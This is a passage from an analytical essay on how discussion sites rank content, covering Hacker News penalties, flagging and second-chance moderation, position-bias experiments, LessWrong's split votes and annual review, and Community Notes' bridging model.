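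The best practical formula in *Comment ranking algorithms* also favoured new comments. It gave each new comment seven imaginary upvotes, which gradually turned into non-votes as the comment aged. The formula produced 0.916 upvotes per visitor, slightly more than the simplified Hacker News formula.

In 2013, the programmer Dan Luu proposed something similar for Hacker News in *Randomize HN*. A story one vote short of the front page may get that vote and then a hundred more, or miss it and end with two. Luu suggested adding a little random noise to every story's rank, so that stories just below the threshold would sometimes appear on the front page. This would also reduce the influence of the few people who read the page of new posts.

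The burden that testing submissions places on readers depends on how many submissions are worth seeing and how long it takes to judge one. A story needs 2.3 expected votes before its own record counts as much as the prior. Based on the votes expected at each rank, that takes roughly 8 minutes in tenth place, 53 minutes in 40th, or seven hours in 40th place on the page of new posts. Testing all of the roughly 1,000 daily submissions would permanently take up about six positions as prominent as tenth place.

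The results would still be rough. If votes arrive independently, an average story with 2.3 expected votes would get five or more about 8% of the time. A story with twice the average appeal would do so about 49% of the time, so a site that promoted stories with at least five votes would miss about half of the more appealing stories.

In the mid-2010s, Hacker News tested exploration by placing a randomly chosen new story on the front page for some users, but dang reported that the median story was too poor for this to work. In the same comment, dang guessed that perhaps 3% of submissions gratify intellectual curiosity. If that is right, six randomly chosen stories would include no such story about 83% of the time.

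Readers also disliked the test, even though it was small. dang later wrote that they had reacted "negatively, even violently" to the random stories because these violated their idea of what the site was supposed to be. dang concluded that it was a mistake to "introduce noise into an emotional relationship". Luu wrote in an update to *Randomize HN* that different settings might have helped, but that choosing stories by hand, as Hacker News now does for its second chances, works better than a purely random method could.

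Neither account includes figures, and the test doesn't show that less intrusive versions would fail. Other users suggested labelling the random stories, putting them at the bottom of the page or showing them only to people who opt in. Exploration may also do less harm on a small site with better submissions. Herman has considered mixing new posts into Bear's trending feed, though carefully, because this would lower its quality.

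### Comparing five orders

A site can spread attention more evenly without randomizing the order. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (Lerman and Hogg, 2014) compared five ways to order the same 100 science stories. The study paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend the stories they thought important, and analysed the choices of 1,518 participants. Participants couldn't see how many recommendations a story had, so the experiment tested position without social influence.

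One group saw the stories in a random order that differed for each person. Lerman and Hogg measured each story's appeal as the share of this group who recommended it, which is close to equal-exposure quality. They compared this with the votes each story got under the other orders. The popularity order put the story with the most votes first, while the activity order put the most recently recommended story first. Another group saw a fixed order, and one more saw its reverse. Lerman and Hogg ran the popularity and activity orders twice each, with different people, to see whether the same stories would get the most votes again.

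| Order | Correlation between votes and appeal | Correlation between the two runs, for the most appealing quarter of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Most recently recommended first | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Most recommended first | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Fixed | 0.36 | (one run) |
| Reverse of fixed | 0.35 | (one run) |

The popularity order hardly changed after the first 50 people, so later votes went mostly to the early leaders. In the activity order, a single vote could return any story to the top, and the story then sank as others received votes. This spread attention more evenly and made the votes a better measure of appeal. All the correlations with appeal are probably somewhat too low, because the estimates of appeal came from only 199 people, or about 19 votes per story.

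The activity order measured stories' appeal best, but the popularity order showed readers more good stories at the time. Lerman and Hogg checked what share of the first 20 positions held stories from the top fifth by appeal. For most people, the share was at least 40% in the popularity order and less than 40% in the activity order, where it also varied a lot. A random order would average 20%.

The activity order would be a poor choice for a busy site. Hacker News gets about 11 upvotes a minute, so a different story would take first place every five seconds or so, and anyone could put a story there with one vote. Lerman and Hogg also suggest a more practical approach, in which a site estimates each item's appeal from an initial group of users, then gives the most appealing items the most visible positions. On a news site, some readers would sort stories for the rest, as visitors to the new-posts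 page already do.

### What a corrected score still gets wrong

Even the site itself can only estimate how many people see a story. As Stoddard pointed out, a site may know how many people loaded a page, but not how many of them looked at a story in the middle of it. Quality News has even less information. If a popular newsletter links to a story's discussion, many people may vote without seeing the front page. Quality News would count their votes but not the extra exposure, so the story would seem more appealing than it is.

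Its upvote rate also doesn't correct for the scores that readers see, although Stoddard's model has a term for them. In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) repeated their earlier experiment with vote counts visible. The counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. People opened fewer stories, but recommended 66% of those they opened, compared with 50% when the counts were hidden. Hogg and Lerman concluded that the counts changed what people liked as well as what they looked at, whereas Krumme and colleagues had found an effect only on what people tried. A high score may therefore help keep a story's upvote rate high.

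A site that can count how often people open an item doesn't have to estimate exposure from rank. Miller suggested ranking by upvotes per view, because when someone views an item without rating it, that tells us something about its quality. But Herman hesitated to count views on Bear, because people vote on a long essay only after reading it, so its votes lag behind its views.

One formula that Herman considered, (upvotes − views) / (age + 4)^gravity, would also favour old posts over new ones. Posts almost always have more views than upvotes, so their scores would be negative and would rise towards zero with age. Posts that nobody had opened would rank above both old and new posts with negative scores.

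Correcting for exposure also makes some fake votes more powerful. Suppose a story spends an hour in 40th place on the page of new posts, where an average story would get 0.33 votes. If five of the author's colleagues vote for it, its estimated upvote rate is 2.8. If an average story had spent that hour in first place, the same five votes would raise its rate only from 1 to about 1.09. But a high rate is hard to maintain. If the colleagues' story moves to tenth place and nobody else votes for it, its rate falls to about 0.4 within an hour. Social Protocols suggests calculating the rate only from a story's most recent exposure, so that a voting ring would need a constant supply of new votes.

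Even a perfect correction would not help with votes based on the headline alone. In Hogg and Lerman's experiments, most people chose stories from just the title and summary, and only about a quarter opened any. A story's appeal at first sight correlated at just 0.42 with the chance that people would recommend it after opening it.

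## Adding judgements that votes do not carry

Corrections for exposure and sample size make better use of the votes a site already has, but they can't separate an interesting story with 300 honest upvotes from one that is merely infuriating, because an upvote looks the same either way. Somebody has to make that judgement separately. On Hacker News, this has mostly been the job of moderators and of readers who flag stories.

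### Penalties

In November 2013 these judgements changed the front page a great deal. In the rankings Shirriff collected, on average about 20% of front-page stories and 38% of second-page stories had a penalty. The front-page figure is lower partly because penalties push stories off the front page. On 11 November, an article titled "Why You Should Never Use MongoDB" had enough votes to spend much of the day in first place, but a penalty kept it at around seventh.

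A penalty multiplies a story's score by a number below 1. Because the formula raises votes to the power 0.8, a penalty of 0.4 makes each vote count for about a third of a vote, and a penalty of 0.1 for about a twentieth. Some penalties were automatic. Any title containing "NSA" got 0.4, and links to many popular sites, including GitHub, YouTube and the Guardian, seemed to get between 0.25 and 0.8. One reader suggested that popular sites were penalized because several people often submit the same article from them at once, which gives it more upvotes than it merits.

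The published code also multiplied the scores of stories classed as "lightweight" by 0.17, so they needed about nine times as many votes as other stories to reach the same rank. This penalty applies Graham's Fluff Principle numerically.

The most abrupt penalty was for controversy. In the published code, it applied to stories with more than 20 comments and more comments than votes, and multiplied their scores by (votes / comments)². On the live site, it seemed to start at 40 comments, and Shirriff suspected that the exponent was 3. If so, a story with 20 votes and 39 comments had no penalty, but one more comment cut its score to an eighth. That is about the score it would have had with two or three votes. One real story fell from 5th place to 22nd when it reached 40 comments, and another fell from 17th to below 60th.

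This rule serves the site's stated purpose, intellectual curiosity, by treating more comments than votes as a sign of a quarrel. But a surplus of comments is another proxy, and anyone who dislikes a story can exploit it by commenting. Shirriff advised readers not to comment on a story with more comments than votes, in case they killed it. The rule also catches good conversations, though moderators correct some of these mistakes. In 2020 dang wrote that they review the stories the detector has caught and switch it off for threads that aren't flamewars.

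Shirriff's own article ran into a different detector. Minutes after it reached the front page, a penalty of 0.2 forced it off, when its votes would have put it in fifth place. Shirriff later heard that the software for detecting voting rings had triggered by mistake. (A reader afterwards saw the article on Hacker News with 705 points, so the mistake apparently didn't bury it for good.)

All these numbers are historical. A January 2026 copy of the Hacker News FAQ gives no thresholds or weights for the penalties still in use.

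### Flags and the people who use them

Readers can flag a story to signal that it does not belong on the site, a judgement that upvotes do not record. According to dang, anyone with at least 31 karma can flag a story. Flags lower its rank, and enough of them "kill" it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from most readers. Users can restore a killed story by vouching for it, and moderators can turn off flags they consider unfair.

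People can use flags to bury views they dislike, so moderators review flagged stories and take flagging privileges away from those who misuse them, as Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News* explained in 2014. In early 2026, after complaints about a political story, the moderator dang checked every account that had flagged it. About half a dozen, a small fraction of the total, seemed to flag only for political reasons. He listed other stories that the rest had flagged, including an introduction to database indexes and a guide to werewolf romance. He described the people who flag political stories as a coalition of those who want less politics on the site and those who dislike the politics of a particular story.

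The list is fair evidence that most of these accounts weren't campaigning, but it doesn't show why they flagged this story, because someone who flags spam every day can still flag political stories from only one side.

Users had argued about the same problem in October 2014, when edwintorok (2014) posted a link to *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)*. The blog post compared stories' ranks with their scores and concluded that the ranking algorithm tended to penalise stories about social issues. dang replied that the code didn't consider social issues, apart from temporary penalties during waves of repetitive stories, and that flags and the voting-ring detector had caused most of the effect. Critics answered that if readers flag one topic more than others and the software acts on the flags, the system is biased against that topic whatever the code contains.

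Both descriptions are accurate. dang accepted that the site was biased against angry, predictable arguments, and defended the bias by saying that such arguments drive away the most thoughtful users and attract people who enjoy a fight. That is a claim about who will be voting in a year, which today's votes can't measure.

The data behind the complaint were weak. One commenter pointed out that the blog post's keywords included "women", for which 13 stories had penalties and 4 did not, but left out "woman", for which 2 had penalties and 7 did not. Two of the penalised stories about females were about mice and mixed-sex animals.

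### Judgement that outsiders can't check

Moderators also lower the rank of whole topics. After the Snowden leaks of 2013 filled the site with near-duplicates, they began to downweight follow-up stories unless they contained significant new information. dang argued that otherwise one theme would fill the front page and people would respond by submitting even more about it. Votes can't prevent this, because people vote on each story separately, and the problem is having 20 on the same topic. The penalty on "NSA" titles was one example, and it had ended by October 2014.

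In June 2023, Reddit was in conflict with its users, and in three weeks Hacker News had over 500 threads about it, with more than 25,000 comments. *Why change the weighting given stories on a given topic without notice?* records a user's complaint that moderators had downweighted the topic without telling anyone. The reply was, "We don't give notice about that kind of thing."

The case was delicate because Y Combinator owns Hacker News and had also funded Reddit. The site's rule is to moderate less when a story is about one of Y Combinator's companies, and the moderator said that any other topic this repetitive would have received a heavier penalty much sooner. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it.

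Fisher, whose flat-earth post lost its place at the top, thought this was closer to curation than censorship. A moderator had evidently read the post and the comments, and gave a polite explanation. The demotion was also visible, since the post sat among much older ones on the page. But Fisher got the explanation by asking, and most readers would not notice that a story was in the wrong place. DeVault (2017), in *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, had to use data to show that moderators fairly often change a story's title and manually adjust its rank.

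Some secrecy is justified. A voting ring that knew what triggers the detector would stay just below the threshold, and submitters who knew about a penalty on "NSA" could leave the term out of their titles. These reasons are much weaker once an action is over. A public log of past penalties, with a reason for each, would let outsiders look for favouritism without helping rings much, but it would also take up moderators' time and start arguments about every entry.

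Editorial judgement serves a site's stated purpose more directly than any formula can. But the ranking then depends on the skill and fairness of a few people whose work nobody else can audit. Submitters who write persuasive emails and users who complain loudest can also sway them.

### Second chances

Moderators also raise stories. Since late 2014, they and a few other reviewers have looked through old submissions for good ones that readers missed, and put these in a "second-chance pool". Software occasionally picks one at random and places it on the lower part of the front page. It soon falls off unless readers upvote it, as dang explained in *Show HN* when the site made the list of these stories public in 2021.

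The software lifts a story by reducing its time decay, adding a few points, or both. Reducing the decay has a much larger effect. Under the published formula, treating a 20-hour-old story with four votes as two hours old has the same effect as raising its votes to about 140. If a story is too old for a small change to work, moderators sometimes email the submitter and suggest posting it again.

Software screens the submissions before the reviewers see them. It considers a user's past submissions but not their karma. dang conceded that this could help people who had already done well, and said that reviewers reduce the effect by choosing the earliest submission of the same story. Because the timing is random, submitters gain nothing from choosing a particular hour to post.

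In 2021 a user asked how much of the front page came from these stories, and dang counted 9 out of 30 at that moment. Two had recently reached first place. One, about a device called Yayagram, had failed nearly a dozen times before, and its eventual success is strong evidence that the earlier failures were bad luck.

Early on, dang judged this the most successful of several experiments, because the chosen stories got upvotes, few flags and comments that praised them. This doesn't show that the reviewers found most of the good stories, and equally good ones may have gone unnoticed. But the method avoids the main problem of the random test, in which readers saw stories that nobody had vetted. It also limits the reviewers' power, since they decide only which stories get an audience and readers decide what happens next.

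Reviewers therefore select stories for the pool that appeal to curiosity, and the extra exposure corrects some of the bad luck on the page of new posts. Authors may suggest their own articles, which leaves the pool open to lobbying, though dang prefers suggestions from people who just came across something good. He had hoped to let everyone review stories and earn karma for finding hits, but had also seen that such mechanisms "get overwhelmed by people trying to game them" as soon as they are open to all.

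Users in the 2021 thread suggested automatically giving extra chances to small technical blogs with a good record. dang replied that how interesting a story is matters, not which site it comes from, and was "suspicious of encoding proxies for that". Most obscure sites aren't interesting, so someone would still have to choose.

### Changing what a vote asks

A site can also try to make the votes themselves reflect better judgement. Bear puts its upvote button only at the end of a post, which brings votes closer to what readers endorse after reading. Herman believes that moving the button there improved the quality of votes, if not the quantity, but gives no figures.

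Hacker News and Reddit can't easily copy this, because most of their stories are on other websites. They could require a click on the link before a vote, but people can click without reading, and a bot can click or scroll as easily as it can vote. The requirement would also stop people from voting if they had read the article elsewhere.

Another option is to hide the scores, which reduces social influence and so helps the ranking reflect equal-exposure quality. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* objects that the forum's readers see a comment's author, karma and agreement score before its text. One remedy discussed under the post is to hide both scores for the first hour, so that a single early vote can't start a cascade. Some users thought hiding them permanently would be too annoying.

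Scores help readers decide what to read in a long thread. An early script for LessWrong, described in *LessWrong anti kibitzer hides comment authors and vote counts*, let each reader choose whether to hide them. If only a few people use such a tool, it improves their own votes but hardly changes the totals.

Hiding scores does not affect position bias, so a voting ring can still push a story up the page. The ring loses only the added benefit of a visible score that makes the story look popular.

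LessWrong made a bigger change in 2022, when it began letting readers cast two separate votes on each comment. One vote records whether they want to see more comments like it, and the other records whether they agree with it. Only the first affects the author's karma and the order of comments. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree* had argued for this change on the grounds that many people upvote only what they agree with. This gives arguments for popular conclusions a large advantage, though the most valuable comments may be careful arguments for unpopular ones.

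When readers vote separately on karma and agreement, a comment can have a karma of +8 and an agreement score of −9. On a site with one vote, the same reactions might roughly cancel out, and the comment would look as if nobody cared about it. The separate votes are meant to distinguish the quality of a contribution from the popularity of its conclusion.

Users disagreed about whether people can judge a comment's quality separately from whether they agree with it. One expected the two votes to differ only in a narrow range of cases, such as excellent arguments for positions that most readers reject. Others found voting twice more work, or feared that people would click "disagree" instead of replying. Some liked being able to reward a thoughtful comment they thought was wrong. These reactions do not measure whether the best comments now rank higher.

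The second vote, on agreement, gives honest voters another way to express disagreement, but it can't stop anyone from using the first to punish an opinion. It therefore works best where most people want the ranking to be fair. If the site added agreement votes to karma, users would have a reason to write what most users already believe.

### Voting again a year later

The most direct way to learn what readers endorse on reflection is to ask them again later. LessWrong does this every winter, when its users review the previous year's posts. By then the posts are between one and two years old, so the excitement has faded and readers have had time to find mistakes.

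The review usually takes about two months. For the first two weeks, users nominate posts, and each post needs two preliminary votes to advance. Users then write reviews for four weeks, and only posts with at least one review reach the final two weeks of voting. The final round uses quadratic voting, in which each voter has a limited budget and the amount used to support a post rises roughly with the square of the strength of support. Backing one favourite very strongly therefore leaves much less for other posts.

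According to *Voting results for the 2024 review*, published in February 2026, users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Only 196 got a review and a positive vote total, and the site chose to display the top 50. Of the 363 voters, 135 cast at least six votes.

The review offers a rare chance to compare early scores with a later judgement. Among the posts in the final vote on 2018, the correlation between karma and the review's result was about 0.36, or about 0.43 without one post that voters had marked down because of its author. If both scores followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.43 would mean that, of two randomly chosen posts, the one with more karma did better in the review about 64% of the time. A similar but cruder comparison for the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users voted on posts from a whole decade, gave a correlation of about 0.47.

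Early scores therefore contain some information about lasting value, but not much. On LessWrong, the relationship looked fairly regular up to about 150 karma and was hard to see above that, which is consistent with the highest scores being due mostly to luck or fashion. But the whole sample was only about 74 posts, and the site had started giving some votes more weight in the middle of that year, which could have inflated the later scores.

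The correlation is also hard to interpret because it leaves out posts that users didn't nominate. Most of those probably had low karma and little lasting value, so including them would strengthen the correlation. On the other hand, people vote mainly for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma. The early score can therefore influence the later judgement that is supposed to test it.

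Weighting votes adds to this circularity. In the 2024 review, LessWrong multiplied each person's votes by a factor that grows with their karma. This makes new accounts nearly useless for manipulating the result, but it gives more influence to people whose own posts did well when first published. Friends with old accounts could still coordinate, and with only 363 voters, a group of 20 would have a noticeable effect. The review also can't help a good post that nobody remembers a year later.

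For a news site, the review's results would arrive long after the news is over. They could still help set the constants in a ranking formula, or show whether penalties fall on stories that readers later value. LessWrong has also tried letting people bet on which posts will do well in the review. The odds provide an earlier estimate, but bettors then have a reason to vote for the posts they have money on.

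### Approval from people who usually disagree

A story can get many votes because one large group loves it. *Bridging* methods instead look for items approved by people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

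The score comes from a model that X has published. It predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The rater intercept measures how generous a rater is in general. The rater's factor and the note's factor represent viewpoints. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. A computer finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, so the factors emerge from who tends to agree with whom, without anyone labelling raters as left-wing or right-wing. The note intercept is the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

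Suppose that 40 raters have a factor of −1 and 10 have a factor of +1, that all of them are equally generous, and that the overall mean is 0.3. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Helpful, group of 40 | Helpful, group of 10 | Share of all ratings | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 40 | 1 | 82% | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| Second note | 28 | 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.40 |

For the first note, the model must predict 1.0 for one group and 0.1 for the other. The midpoint, 0.55, is 0.25 above the overall mean, so the note's intercept is 0.25, and its factor of −0.45 accounts for the difference between the groups. The second note gets 70% from both groups, so its factor is zero and its intercept is 0.40. A simple count would put the first note ahead, but bridging ranks the second higher. A threshold of 0.40, which X has used for its basic model, would publish only the second.

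The real model also pulls all its estimates towards zero, and pulls the intercepts harder than the factors. A note with few ratings therefore can't easily get a high score, much as with the Bayesian averages. When viewpoint can explain a note's approval, that approval adds little to the note's score.

On Community Notes, approval across a divide seems to go together fairly well with accuracy, though the two are not the same. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) examined a sample of 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Accuracy is probably easier to achieve on a topic with an established scientific literature than on breaking news.

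Community notes are weak on speed and coverage. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. The average delay before publication had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 but was still about two weeks. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) that reposts and likes fell by nearly half once a note appeared on a post. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller because most posts had already done most of their spreading before the note appeared.

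Stories last only a few hours on a front page, so ranking them could hardly take that long. Hacker News would also have to record who saw a story and passed over it, because upvotes alone contain no negative ratings. Bridging may also suit the site's purpose badly. A dense proof that delights mathematicians and bores everyone else fits the guidelines well, but it would not win broad approval.

Bridging makes ordinary vote-stuffing less effective, since 100 more votes from the same side mostly change the note's factor, but it can be manipulated in other ways. If three of the seven people in the smaller group who liked the second note switch to "unhelpful", approval in that group falls to 40% and the note's intercept to 0.25, so three raters out of 50 can block it. A patient group could also fake a viewpoint by rating other notes as its opponents do, then give its own note the approval it lacks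 from that side.

### Asking readers directly

A site can survey readers about whichever target it chooses, such as whether a story was worth the time it took. YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Because few viewers answer, it trains a model to predict how the others would have rated the videos. This brings back part of the original problem, since the model has to predict ratings from behaviour.

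Companies worry that such signals will drive users away. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the effects on daily use were small and differed in direction between platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had worked on ranking at large platforms. It concludes that ranking by measures of quality often lowers engagement at first but can improve user retention.

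One of the clearest examples involves notifications rather than ranking. When Facebook sent people fewer of them, visits fell at first, but after about a year people were using the app more than before. Anyone who had stopped the experiment after a few weeks would have concluded the opposite. The evidence comes mostly from the companies, which choose what to disclose, and it doesn't show that every better feed eventually regains the use it loses at first.

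Hacker News could run a simple survey by picking readers at random a week after they opened a story and asking whether they were glad to have read it. With 100 answers per story, the estimated share of glad readers would usually be within 10 percentage points of the true share. Covering 30 front-page stories a day would take 3,000 answers. *Beyond the Front Page* puts the site's traffic at over ten million visits a month, or about 330,000 a day, so the site would need an answer on roughly one visit in 110. If only a tenth of the people asked replied, about one visit in 11 would have to include a question, which many readers would find irritating.

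The answers would come too late to rank the same day's stories, but they could show which kinds of story the votes overrate. They would also be harder to fake than votes, because a voting ring can't choose whom the site asks. Authors could still ask for good ratings at the end of their articles, and people who reply may differ from those who don't.
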